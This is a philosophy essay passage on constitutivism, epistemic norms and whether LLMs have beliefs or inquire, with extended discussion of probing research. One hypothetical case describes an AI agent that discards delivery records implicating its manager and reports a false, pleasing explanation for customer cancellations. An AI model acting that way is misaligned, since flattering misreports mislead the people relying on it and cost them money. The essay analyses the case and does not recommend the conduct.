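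Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under it. Someone who plays chess, or gives up chess for gardening, is acting intentionally throughout. Second, a person who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is itself an exercise of agency. She can't set agency aside while she considers the question, as a chess player can leave the game while considering whether it is worth playing. So if the shmagent really joins the argument and asks for a reason, he is already an agent.

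Ferrero denies that anyone could argue against the norms of agency from outside it. He doesn't claim that everything is an agent, or that agents have to remain agents. He calls agency "ontologically optional" and accepts that people can fall asleep or deliberately make themselves unconscious.

Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for this. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He also cites Enoch's point that being unable to avoid something does not make it worth doing. It is pointless to ask whether someone falling from a great height should be falling.

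Silverstein prefers to ask who is raising the question. An agent may wonder whether to remain one, as people do when they consider a nap or a general anaesthetic, or as a soldier might before jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. The agent can answer by the norms of agency, and sometimes the answer is to stop being an agent. But Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense coming from a being that is not an agent, because anyone who asks what reasons there are must ask from the point of view of agency. He concludes that the shmagent has not found a question that constitutivists leave unanswered.

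In *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Flowerree calls the result an impasse. Constitutivists dismiss the shmagent's question because they think reasons exist only within agency. Realists, who think some reasons hold independently of agency, will say that this assumes what constitutivists need to prove. But Flowerree thinks Enoch asks too much when he demands a reason for taking part, since someone who takes up croquet on a whim still has a reason to follow the rules while playing.

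Both replies work best against someone who asks for a reason, because a being that never asks for one does not contradict itself by ignoring the norms of agency.

### Opting out of belief

Even if agency is special, belief might not be. Flowerree compares the standard for beliefs with the standard for knives. A good knife is sharp, but someone only spreading butter has no reason to sharpen hers. Similarly, a good belief is a true one, but that doesn't yet give anyone a reason to get rid of a false one.

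She then considers a woman called Alex, who reads psychological research suggesting that people who rate themselves and their prospects too highly are happier and more successful. Alex decides to stop being a believer and become a "schmeliever", who lets optimism govern what she thinks. Alex is an agent asking whether to regulate her beliefs by truth, and it is not obvious that she has chosen badly, so constitutivists can't dismiss her question as they dismiss the shmagent's.

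Showing that Alex can't stop believing wouldn't help. Flowerree describes Sam, who has a paranoid conviction that the postal service is spying on him. Paranoid thoughts have a standard too, in the sense that some are better examples of paranoia than others. Sam may never be free of them, but he has no reason to become good at paranoia.

Papineau goes further and denies that belief has any norm of its own. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs. Doctors have a moral duty to learn what cures their patients, and a football supporter has a personal reason to get the fixture list right. But he thinks that without ordinary moral or personal reasons like these, nothing requires a person's beliefs to be true. He gives the example of John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John feels well and never takes the test, so he goes on believing, falsely, that he is healthy.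 Papineau says John has done nothing wrong if the truth would make no practical difference to anyone.

Many people would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau doesn't dispute the word, but he compares it to calling a chess move weak. Suppose you don't care who wins and your opponent would be badly distressed to lose. Advancing the queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do it. Papineau is also willing to grant that people can't help matching their beliefs to the evidence they already have, since evolution would have favoured beliefs that respond to the surroundings and not to wishes. (John avoids new evidence, but he doesn't defy any that he has.) In the same way, people can't help blinking when something flies at their eyes, even if they would win a bet by not blinking.

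Papineau also distinguishes being subject to a norm from being sensitive to it. Perhaps someone counts as a believer only if a norm of truth makes some difference to how she thinks, just as she counts as a chess player only if she pays some attention to the rules. But this describes believers and leaves open whether it is always good to think as they do.

Flowerree tries to defend epistemic norms, the norms about what to believe, by grounding them in agency. An agent sets ends, and she can't set out to change the world without some picture of how it already is, which she must keep up to date. Flowerree treats beliefs as part of an action, as paint is part of a painting, whereas others treat them as a separate tool for bringing the action about. Flowerree can then tell anyone who asks why they should be a believer that they are an agent and that agency requires it.

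This is an improvement, because it ties belief to something much harder to opt out of, but Alex is still a problem. She has a picture of the world, updates it and acts on it, though it is rosier than her evidence supports. The argument shows that agents need beliefs accurate enough to act on, but not that they must follow the evidence wherever it leads. Flowerree also holds that believing well is part of acting well, so she can say that Alex acts less well than she might. But Alex is happier and more successful, and could reasonably ask what is wrong with how she acts.

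### Beings that were never agents

In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) applies the shmagency objection to norms of structural rationality, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together. For example, it is irrational to intend to catch a train, believe that you must leave now to catch it, and not intend to leave now. Constitutivists might say that nobody counts as an agent without such norms.

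Leffler separates two meanings of "normative". A norm may apply to someone, or it may also have force for her. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought the rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about them. A guest who eats with his hands at a formal dinner has broken the rules whatever he thinks of them. Whether he has any reason to follow them is a separate question.

Ferrero's reply concerns agents who try to argue their way out of agency. Leffler considers beings whose psychology was different from the start. He imagines intelligent, knowledgeable Martians who do something that looks just like deliberating, but whose beliefs and desires simply cause their movements. Nothing in them corresponds to Korsgaard's principles, so by her standards they were never agents and don't have to escape from agency. Leffler calls this modal escapability. He thinks the Martians are sophisticated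 enough for us to want our norms to cover them, and that a view like Korsgaard's cannot explain why the norms would.

A constitutivist might answer that one should be an agent because agency is valuable. Leffler replies that something slightly different from agency could be just as valuable. Someone might follow the norm on means and ends except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. It would be very hard to tell her apart from an ordinary rational person, and hard to show that her way of living has less value.

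One could also answer that the Martians are agents after all. Ferrero understands agency broadly, as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and the Martians might have it, since they seem to deliberate well. But the more kinds of psychology a definition of agency includes, the fewer norms a constitutivist can derive from what they all have in common.

### A near-inquirer

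An ordinary business task provides a similar case about inquiry. Suppose a company that sells meal kits asks an AI agent why so many customers cancel. The agent reads the cancellation forms and suspects the price. It compares regions where the company charges different prices, finds the same cancellation rate in each, and drops the idea. It then notices that many customers leave soon after a late delivery.

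So far the agent is behaving like an inquirer. But its developers built it to write reports that please clients, and it runs tests only because wrong reports usually annoy them. In this case, the manager who commissioned the report also chose the delivery firm, and nobody will check the findings. The agent drops the delivery records and looks for another explanation that the figures don't obviously contradict. It reports that customers have grown tired of cooking.

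One could say that the agent was trying to find out what report would please the manager, not why customers cancel, and that it succeeded. If so, it broke no norm of inquiry into cancellations, just as someone playing draughts breaks no rule of chess. One could also say that the agent was inquiring into cancellations, but badly. García-Carpintero's pitcher was still playing baseball when he threw illegal spitballs, and the agent did let the evidence change its mind about the price.

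Whether the agent's inquiry fell short depends on when it turned away from the evidence. If it first established that late deliveries were the cause and then wrote something else, it inquired well but its report was false. A human consultant who did this would have inquired properly and then lied. If the agent abandoned the delivery records before establishing anything from them, its inquiry fell short.

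*Agency and Architectural Limits* would reject both descriptions, because it denies that systems built on optimization can respond to norms. It compares such a system to a recording played in a courtroom, which may produce the same words as a witness but isn't governed by the norms of testimony. It adds that the resemblance breaks down when objectives conflict. That fits the meal-kit agent, whose work looked like honest research until the truth became unwelcome. But it also fits a dishonest consultant, to whom the norms clearly apply, so the breakdown alone can't show that a system isn't bound by them.

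Whichever description is right, the company has a good complaint, because it paid for the real reason and will now waste money on simpler recipes. Much as Papineau would expect, the complaint rests on what the company was promised and what the mistake will cost, and needs no special norm of inquiry. If the manager had instead asked for a plausible story to use in a training exercise, and everyone knew it was fiction, the agent could have gone through the same steps without wronging anyone. A constitutivist can reply that the norms of inquiry don't apply to writing fiction. But the two cases differ only in what the company asked for and expected to receive.

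### When the makers choose

Ferrero's defence of agency does not transfer easily to inquiry. Inquiry doesn't include every other activity, as he says agency does, since people who sing in the shower are not usually trying to answer a question. It does have something like the other feature he finds in agency, because anyone who asks whether she should inquire is already trying to answer a question, and so can't argue against inquiry without inquiring. But this shows only that she is inquiring into that one question. She may conclude that she has no reason to find out why customers cancel, and stop there, just as Silverstein does something in his office in order to leave it.

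A constitutivist could point out that the meal-kit agent has to do some inquiry to please the manager, since it must find out what he wants to hear and which figures he is likely to know. If the agent has beliefs, which is disputed, Flowerree's argument might imply that it must keep an accurate picture of the manager and the data. It could do this perfectly and still blame the cooking, because a norm on what the agent believes does not govern what it tells people. John's case also shows that a norm of matching one's beliefs to one's evidence does not require anyone to look for more.

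The agent also differs from a human being in that its developers can ask, before it exists, whether to build something that follows the evidence or something that follows the client's mood. Silverstein would have no grounds for calling their question unintelligible, because they are agents deciding what to do. They also have ordinary reasons to consider, such as honesty, the money that pleased clients bring in, and the harm that false reports could do. Leffler had to imagine a being on Mars with a different psychology from the start, but a company might build and sell an agent like that.

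Constitutivists can reply that how something came to exist doesn't affect which norms bind it. Parents may have a child for many reasons, but once she is an agent, the norms of agency bind her. Similarly, if developers build a real inquirer, the norms of inquiry bind it even if the developers only wanted to make money. Flowerree's example of a croquet player supports this, since the player has a reason to follow the rules while she plays, whatever led her to start.

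This is a fair reply, but it applies only if the developers have built an inquirer. Papineau thought that evolution may have left people unable to defy the evidence in front of them. AI systems do not share that history. An agent that matches its answers to the evidence does so because its developers built and trained it that way, and they could have made it differently.

A constitutivist could count the meal-kit agent as an inquirer, so that the norms bind it. Then inquirers ought to value truth, but the company still receives a false report. Or she could reserve "inquirer" for systems that do value truth, which makes step 1 true by definition. To tell whether it had hired an inquirer, the company would then have to find out what the agent does when a false answer would please the client more than a true one, besides watching it read forms and compare prices.

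## Do AI systems have the beliefs and questions that inquiry needs?

When the monitor showed steady memory use, the debugging agent dropped its guess that the program was running out of memory. If a human engineer had done this, we would say that she suspected a memory problem, checked for it and changed her mind. Step 2 of the argument, the claim that this AI system inquires, seems to require that we describe the agent in a similar way. An inquirer has an unsettled question, beliefs that bear on it and, on Haziza's account, an inquiring attitude.

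The agent's words are weak evidence that it has beliefs or questions. It writes "memory is not the cause", but it learned to write from people, who say such things when they believe them, and it may have learned the phrase without the belief. So some researchers have looked for beliefs inside the network.

### Reading a network

Economists can measure how confident a person is in a claim by asking her to announce a probability x that it is true. They pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents if she announces 0.7, but only 75 cents if she announces 0.5 and 70 cents if she announces 1. However confident she is, her expected payment is highest when x matches her real confidence, which gives her a reason to answer honestly.

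Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work on an LLM, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. They also thought that LLMs behave in too few ways to infer beliefs from their behaviour, since the models only output text and don't plan far ahead. That is less true of an agent that spends hours looking for a fault. But researchers can read every number in an LLM's network and change any of them, which they can't do with people.

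An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of computation then update these lists and mix in information from earlier tokens. From the last token's final list, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

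A probe is a separate, usually much smaller model that takes only the LLM's activations as input, not the text. A researcher runs the LLM on many sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and trains the probe to tell from the activations which sentences are true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and constant it learned from the examples. It classifies a sentence as true if the result is above zero.

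If there were only two activations per sentence, each sentence would be a point on a sheet of paper. The true sentences might cluster at the upper right and the false ones at the lower left. The weights would define an arrow from one cluster to the other, and the probe would classify a new sentence by how far along the arrow it fell. Real models have thousands of activations, but the method is the same. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan alone to judge whether someone believes a claim.

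### Four conditions on a belief

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting some difference other than whether the model believes them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy condition requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to an LLM is to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The choice of questions matters, as it does for someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, who would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later.

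A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth, because on any list of settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being something that most Westerners believe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on plain statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann also tested this method on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

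Coherence requires the representation to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and to work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but anything with coherent beliefs should be confident that the number is either even or odd. Coherence isn't enough either, because what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too.

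Uniformity requires the same probe to work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. But Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for each subject, and we would be unable to read it. Failing the test may therefore be due more to the probe's limits than to a lack of belief in the model.

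The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Researchers test this by altering the model's activations. Suppose a model picks an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If it switches to the newspaper when researchers make it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it was probably relying on that representation. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that without such a test, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might never use it.

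Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a system that is trying to deceive as much as one that is trying to tell the truth, so the fact that a system has and uses beliefs does not show that it aims to tell the truth.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to LLMs. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations running through the layers, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In large models, the probes separated truth from falsehood well. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior, which supports the use condition. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, so Marks and Tegmark's result may partly reflect narrow training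 data. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that LLMs can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it plays the right role. Their evidence is better than what the early probes provided, but it is weakest on coherence, where those probes failed. Researchers also can't tell whether a probe is detecting truth or what most people believe unless they test it on false claims that most people believe.

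### Representing a world, and revising the picture

Theories of mental representation offer another test. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from these theories: a system's internal states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that LLMs meet all five.

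One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave the model the rules or described a board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers could also use probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them. It seems to have worked out the state of the board from indirect evidence, which is much of what a detective does.

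Inquirers also have to revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how an LLM's beliefs should change over time, partly because the tools for measuring this were immature. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies a simple case, in which ordinary LLMs are given long strings of symbols from a random process that moves between hidden states. An ideal observer who saw only the symbols could keep updating the probability of each hidden state. Researchers call this list of probabilities the belief state.

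The researchers let each model read at least 15,000 tokens, trained a linear probe on 1,000 positions after that, and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes could recover the belief states. The researchers also compared the probes with controls for the possibility that the models were tracking only the probabilities of the next symbol. These can differ from beliefs about the hidden state, since two such beliefs may agree on the next symbol and disagree about later ones. In one process, Mess3, the two kinds of information are equivalent for a linear probe, and there the probes correctly found nothing extra.

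"Belief" is a technical term here, and a hidden state in a random process is very different from a bug in someone's software. But the debugging agent similarly needs to assign a degree of confidence to each of several explanations and revise it after each test.

An inquirer's beliefs should also remain stable when nothing relevant has changed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers presented a model with a false statement and, after the model rejected it, argued back using a branching script. They could appeal to the relationship between speaker and model, question how the model knew, exploit something it had conceded, or dispute its argument. The models, from October 2025 and February 2026, failed to defend some of the claims that the researchers had picked as likely core beliefs. The researchers count this as evidence against treating those claims as core beliefs under the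 conditions they tested. They rightly don't infer that the models have no core beliefs, since a model may give in without changing its belief, just as a tired witness may agree with a bullying lawyer and still believe her original testimony.

### If a belief must answer to truth

These tests assume that a state is a belief if it functions as one. Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that on some common views of belief this isn't enough and that LLMs, given their structure, can't have beliefs.

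She divides theories of belief into three classes. Some deny that there is any norm of belief. Mere constitutivist theories, as she calls them, accept a norm but hold that it is true only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativist theories give the norm more force. She concludes that if either a mere constitutivist or a normativist theory is right, LLMs can't have attitudes like beliefs or intentions. The conclusion about intentions matters as much as the one about beliefs, because an intention to find out was the most promising substitute for curiosity in an LLM agent.

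An argument of this kind could run as follows:

1. A belief is by its nature subject to a norm of truth.
2. A state is subject to that norm only if the thing that has it can regulate it for truth.
3. An LLM cannot regulate its states for truth, because its structure and training fit it only for predicting text.
4. So no state of an LLM is a belief.

Premise 3 is doubtful. It resembles an argument by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare LLM doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and as a by-product they came to track the truth about many things. Likewise, tracking the board is a good way to predict Othello moves. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy, and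 add that developers train models for other purposes after the text-prediction stage.

A defender of premise 3 could answer that the goal still affects what an LLM writes. If an LLM has to continue a blog post by someone who thinks the moon landings were fake, it will write falsehoods. But those falsehoods don't show what the LLM believes, just as a novelist who writes the same post for a character doesn't stop believing in the moon landings.

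One can reject premise 1, as Papineau does when he denies that belief has a norm of its own. Nothing about the nature of belief would then rule out LLMs having beliefs.

Premise 2 depends on what makes the norm part of belief. In an Oxford thesis, Schnurr (2017) discusses four versions of the view that belief is essentially normative. These versions have quite different implications for LLMs.

If the norm belongs to the concept of belief, then calling a state a belief means judging it by whether it is true. An LLM's belief could therefore be incorrect even if the LLM does nothing to regulate it, just as a knife can be blunt without regulating its edge. So it is hard to see how a purely conceptual norm could exclude LLMs, unless the concept also requires regulation for truth, as Shah and Velleman hold. In that case, the result depends on premise 3.

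In another version, a believer has the purpose of believing something only if it is true. An LLM may well lack that purpose, but so does someone who hears the rain and simply comes to believe that it is raining.

A third version treats truth as the function of belief, and a function usually comes from a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the right kind of selection, but what it selects for is less clear. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model may predict their sentences better by representing what people tend to say than by representing which city is the capital. When developers train an agent on tasks with an independent check, such as whether a repaired program runs, they select more directly for getting things right. There may therefore be a stronger case that the debugging agent has beliefs about crashes than that it has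 beliefs about capital cities.

Finally, the norm may belong to belief itself, so that someone with a false belief has gone wrong regardless of what concepts anyone applies. This supports premise 2 best, assuming that only something able to respond to the norm can go wrong in this sense. But that requirement must be loose enough to include the dog that hears a car and believes its owner is home. If the dog meets it by correcting itself when a stranger gets out, the debugging agent may meet it too.

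The argument also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to derive an AI system's values from the nature of inquiry. They might defend step 1 by making a strong norm of truth part of belief, and so part of inquiry. But the stronger that norm is, the stronger Hernandez Flowerman's reason for denying that the system has beliefs, and the harder it is to establish step 2.

### Questions and curiosity

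None of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions requires a system to have a question. A model could meet all four and only recite what it represents as true. It might also represent a claim as 50% likely, as it should the claim that the number of stars is even, without wondering whether the claim is true.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about whether chatbots act on goals. They hold that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. So they ask whether chatbots' output is stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Chatbots' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that would support this explanation, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

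For the debugging agent, stability would mean finding another way to measure memory if the memory monitor were missing, and running much the same investigation if the engineer worded the request differently. If the agent abandoned the search whenever the wording changed, we would have little reason to say that it intended to find out anything.

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard argues that AI models lack curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as truth, knowledge and understanding. Her main subject is creativity, which she illustrates with two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse, one by following a plan and the other by working it out as she goes. Brainard argues that only the second is creative, because creative work explores something its maker doesn't yet know. She concludes that creativity requires curiosity and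 that current AI lacks both.

She uses "current" to mean the language models that the public could use in the summer of 2023, and she doesn't claim that being artificial rules out curiosity. She reports that Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4 had no scratchpad for intermediate steps and didn't go back over its answers unless a user asked. The debugging agent doesn't have these limitations, since it keeps a record of its tests and drops guesses that fail. But these abilities don't give it a motive to inquire. It looks into the crash because the engineer told it to, and nothing so far suggests that it would have done so otherwise.

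Even if Brainard's claim still holds, it doesn't defeat step 2. The detective on a flat fee can inquire into who took the necklace without being curious about it. Flavio was probably the most curious person at the wedding, and he lost count because he was curious about the moustache at table 13. Curiosity would matter more to an argument from inquiry to a general love of truth, because a curious agent pursues some questions that nobody has set.

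In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy. They don't look for one attitude that separates inquirers from everything else. A sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust both rank low on this profile. The larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to attach itself.

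Chai and Railton write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". Any action rests on an expectation, and since the outcome may differ, acting also tests one's picture of the world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and discovered strong moves in this way, without studying human games.

The debugging agent scores well here. It represents the program, expects memory use to climb, runs a test, and revises its view when the expectation proves wrong. It scores lower on autonomy because the engineer chose its goal. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most goals of AI agents, while the agents choose sub-goals and plans. The agent can still inquire, just as a junior engineer can when her manager assigns her the same fault.

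But an account this broad is a problem for step 1. If acting and learning from the result is inquiry, the vacuum cleaner inquires, in a small way, into where the dust is, yet few people would say it values truth. Chai and Railton also treat self-regulation in the light of norms as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents, not as one of the basic seven. So a system could do well on all seven, and inquire in their sense, without guiding itself by any norm of truth.

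### Answers from something that wants nothing

Developers could also try to build AI systems that don't want anything. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and make predictions without goals of its own. They offered it as a safer alternative to AI agents, whose goals might conflict with people's.

Suppose the meal-kit company used such a system. The manager enters the records and asks why customers cancel. The system gives an 85% probability that late deliveries are the main cause and a 10% probability that boredom with cooking is. Truth is the standard for the answer, and evidence regulates it. The system has no wish to please the manager or to find out about his customers.

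It would be odd to say that the system has inquired. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count systems that recognise handwritten digits or predict protein structures as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. If inquiry is a form of agency, a system that only predicts doesn't inquire. The manager is the one inquiring, and the system is his instrument, like the search program that finds the faulty version of some software.

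The case becomes harder if the manager asks which test would best separate the remaining explanations. The predictor suggests comparing two neighbourhoods that differ only in their delivery firm. He makes the comparison, enters the result and asks again. After ten rounds, he and the predictor have together done everything that an investigating agent does. If he writes a short script that carries out each suggested comparison, enters the result and stops when one explanation passes 95%, the search can go on without him. The predictor hasn't changed, but together with the script it now acts, learns from the outcome and stops when it has an answer.

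Someone who thinks that inquirers must want the truth can deny that this combination inquires. Step 1 then wouldn't apply to it, though it would still give the company reliable answers. Or they can say that the combination inquires and that its drive towards 95% is a way of wanting the truth about cancellations. But that drive comes from a few lines of script that the manager wrote, and he could as easily have written the script to stop at the first explanation that didn't involve his delivery firm.

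## Can an AI system be subject to a norm, or only conform to one?

The manager's script stops when one explanation passes 95%. If it stopped at 60%, he could complain that it had closed the inquiry too soon. But a few lines of code don't seem capable of doing wrong, so he would probably blame whoever wrote them. When an AI system that investigates on its own makes a mistake, it is less obvious whether the system itself is at fault or only the people behind it.

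A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as it should when it switches the boiler on at 19. If it didn't, its owner would have it repaired, but nobody would scold it. A chess player who keeps her bishop on the diagonals also behaves as she should, but she does it because of the rule. If she learned that she was playing a variant with different rules for bishops, she would follow those instead. Someone who plays at a club does more than follow the rules, because she and the other players can also hold each other to them. If her opponent slides a bishop sideways, she tells him to put it back. If he says that she touched her rook and must now move it, she either moves it or argues that she only brushed it with her sleeve.

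Suppose the debugging agent reports that the program crashes whenever a customer's record lacks a date of birth. The engineer then shows it a log from Tuesday, when the program processed eleven such records without crashing. The agent writes that its explanation was wrong and starts looking again. A good inquirer would do the same, and so would a system that backs down whenever a user sounds doubtful.

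### Norms that come with the aim of truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether coherence norms apply to language models. These are norms of structural rationality, like the ones Leffler discusses, for the beliefs someone has at one time. The simplest forbids contradictory beliefs, such as that Paris is in France and that it isn't. A person who believes both is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her. A toaster is arational, which means that no such norm applies to it, so it can't violate one.

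One account of why coherence norms apply to anything starts with the claim that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so anyone who holds both has at least one defective belief. The norm against contradiction therefore follows from the standard of truth.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, lacks this standard. Its internal states function correctly if they help it predict the next token, even when they represent the world falsely. The training text also contradicts itself, and a model that learns it well should reproduce the contradictions. They conclude that pretrained models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

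Further training can make truth part of what a model's internal states are for, so that they can count as beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model's weights so that its outputs score higher. If people rate truthful answers higher, training selects the model's internal states partly for making its answers truthful. Developers could also connect a model to the world through a camera, or train it on text they chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't make truth part of the model's purpose.

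Some coherence norms concern degrees of belief, or credences. An LLM assigns probabilities to tokens and not to claims, so Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and ds(p) is the total for all the ways of saying no. If a model gives 60% to assent, 20% to dissent and the rest to evasive answers, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. They note that this measures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

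Suppose a system has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. These credences are incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability, because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If it rains, the system scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it stays dry, it scores 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have been more accurate either way, scoring 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the world is like. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. A pretrained model doesn't have that aim, so the proof gives it no such reason.

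The account is most open to dispute where it derives a standard for a model's states from the model's training. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false. If the raters also reward flattery, flattery becomes part of the purpose of the model's states. The meal-kit agent, which its developers built to please clients, may have few states for which truth is the standard, even if its network has the same design as the debugging agent's.

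It is also hard to tell whether the norms have any effect. If a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to believe coherently, or it may be accurately predicting contradictory text. In related work, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on data whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the data was, and the researchers think this largely supports the view that the norms are effective. But the same result would be expected from a model that had simply learned its data well.

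They argue that norms on revising beliefs in light of evidence do not yet apply to language models, even those trained for truthfulness, because it is unclear what evidence could be for a system without perception. If so, no norm of this kind required the agent to retract its claim when it saw Tuesday's log. A coherence norm might still apply, since the agent can't coherently accept the log and still believe that a missing date of birth always causes a crash. But it could restore coherence by giving up the belief or by rejecting the log, and a coherence norm alone doesn't favour either option.

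The argument about perception is more convincing for a model that only continues text than for an agent that can run a program and read the result. The result depends on what the program did, much as a camera's image depends on what is in front of it. If this kind of dependence is enough for the result to count as evidence, the agent has evidence about what the program did.

### Conforming and taking part

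When a person says that a program crashes whenever a date of birth is missing, her colleagues can ask how she knows. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) bases its account of language on such exchanges. Suppose you say "There is a tiger", but the animal is a large tabby cat. Anyone who heard you could assume that you believed there was a tiger, and therefore a four-legged animal, and that you had a good reason to believe it, because your words committed you to all of this.

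Like a human speaker, an image-captioning model produces "There is a tiger" when shown a picture of one. Schlangen calls this norm conformance. For human speakers, he thinks, the connection between tigers and the word "tiger" includes an "ought" that people can dispute. They can question whether the word applies, for instance by pointing out that the animal has spots and must be a leopard, or ask why anyone should accept that way of using the word. Norm participation means treating norms as reasons that people can offer, request and challenge.

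These disputes are common in conversation. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Occasionally a court has to settle one. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes count as vegetables for tax purposes, although biologists classify them as fruit.

Schlangen argues that developers could make a system so accurate that nobody needs to correct it only if the training data contained a single correct set of norms. They probably don't, since people disagree about how to apply even ordinary words. Gardeners, for example, disagree about which plants are weeds. The debugging agent could face a similar problem with the word "crash". If the program froze for ten minutes on Tuesday and then recovered, the engineer and her colleagues might reasonably disagree about whether it crashed.

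Schlangen was writing about the systems of 2022. When he asked a version of GPT-3 which of two objects was green, it repeated its earlier description of the colour. The debugging agent did much better when it recognised that the log challenged its claim and withdrew the claim. If the engineer had said that a ten-minute freeze was a crash, the agent could have replied that she had originally asked about nights when the program stopped completely. In conversation, at least, it can do much of what Schlangen describes as participation.

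His other reason for doubt has held up better. He says a system can't "suffer the consequences" of its commitments, so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for them. An engineer who keeps making careless claims loses her colleagues' trust and perhaps her job. A company could record how often each AI agent had to withdraw a claim and give the unreliable ones less work. But this would be a consequence for the agent only if the agent had something to lose.

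### If every norm has a price

*Agency and Architectural Limits* argues that a system built on optimisation could not become a participant, however much its conversation improved. According to the paper, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as fixed, whatever it could gain by crossing them (incommensurability), and must be able to halt when it is about to cross one (apophatic responsiveness).

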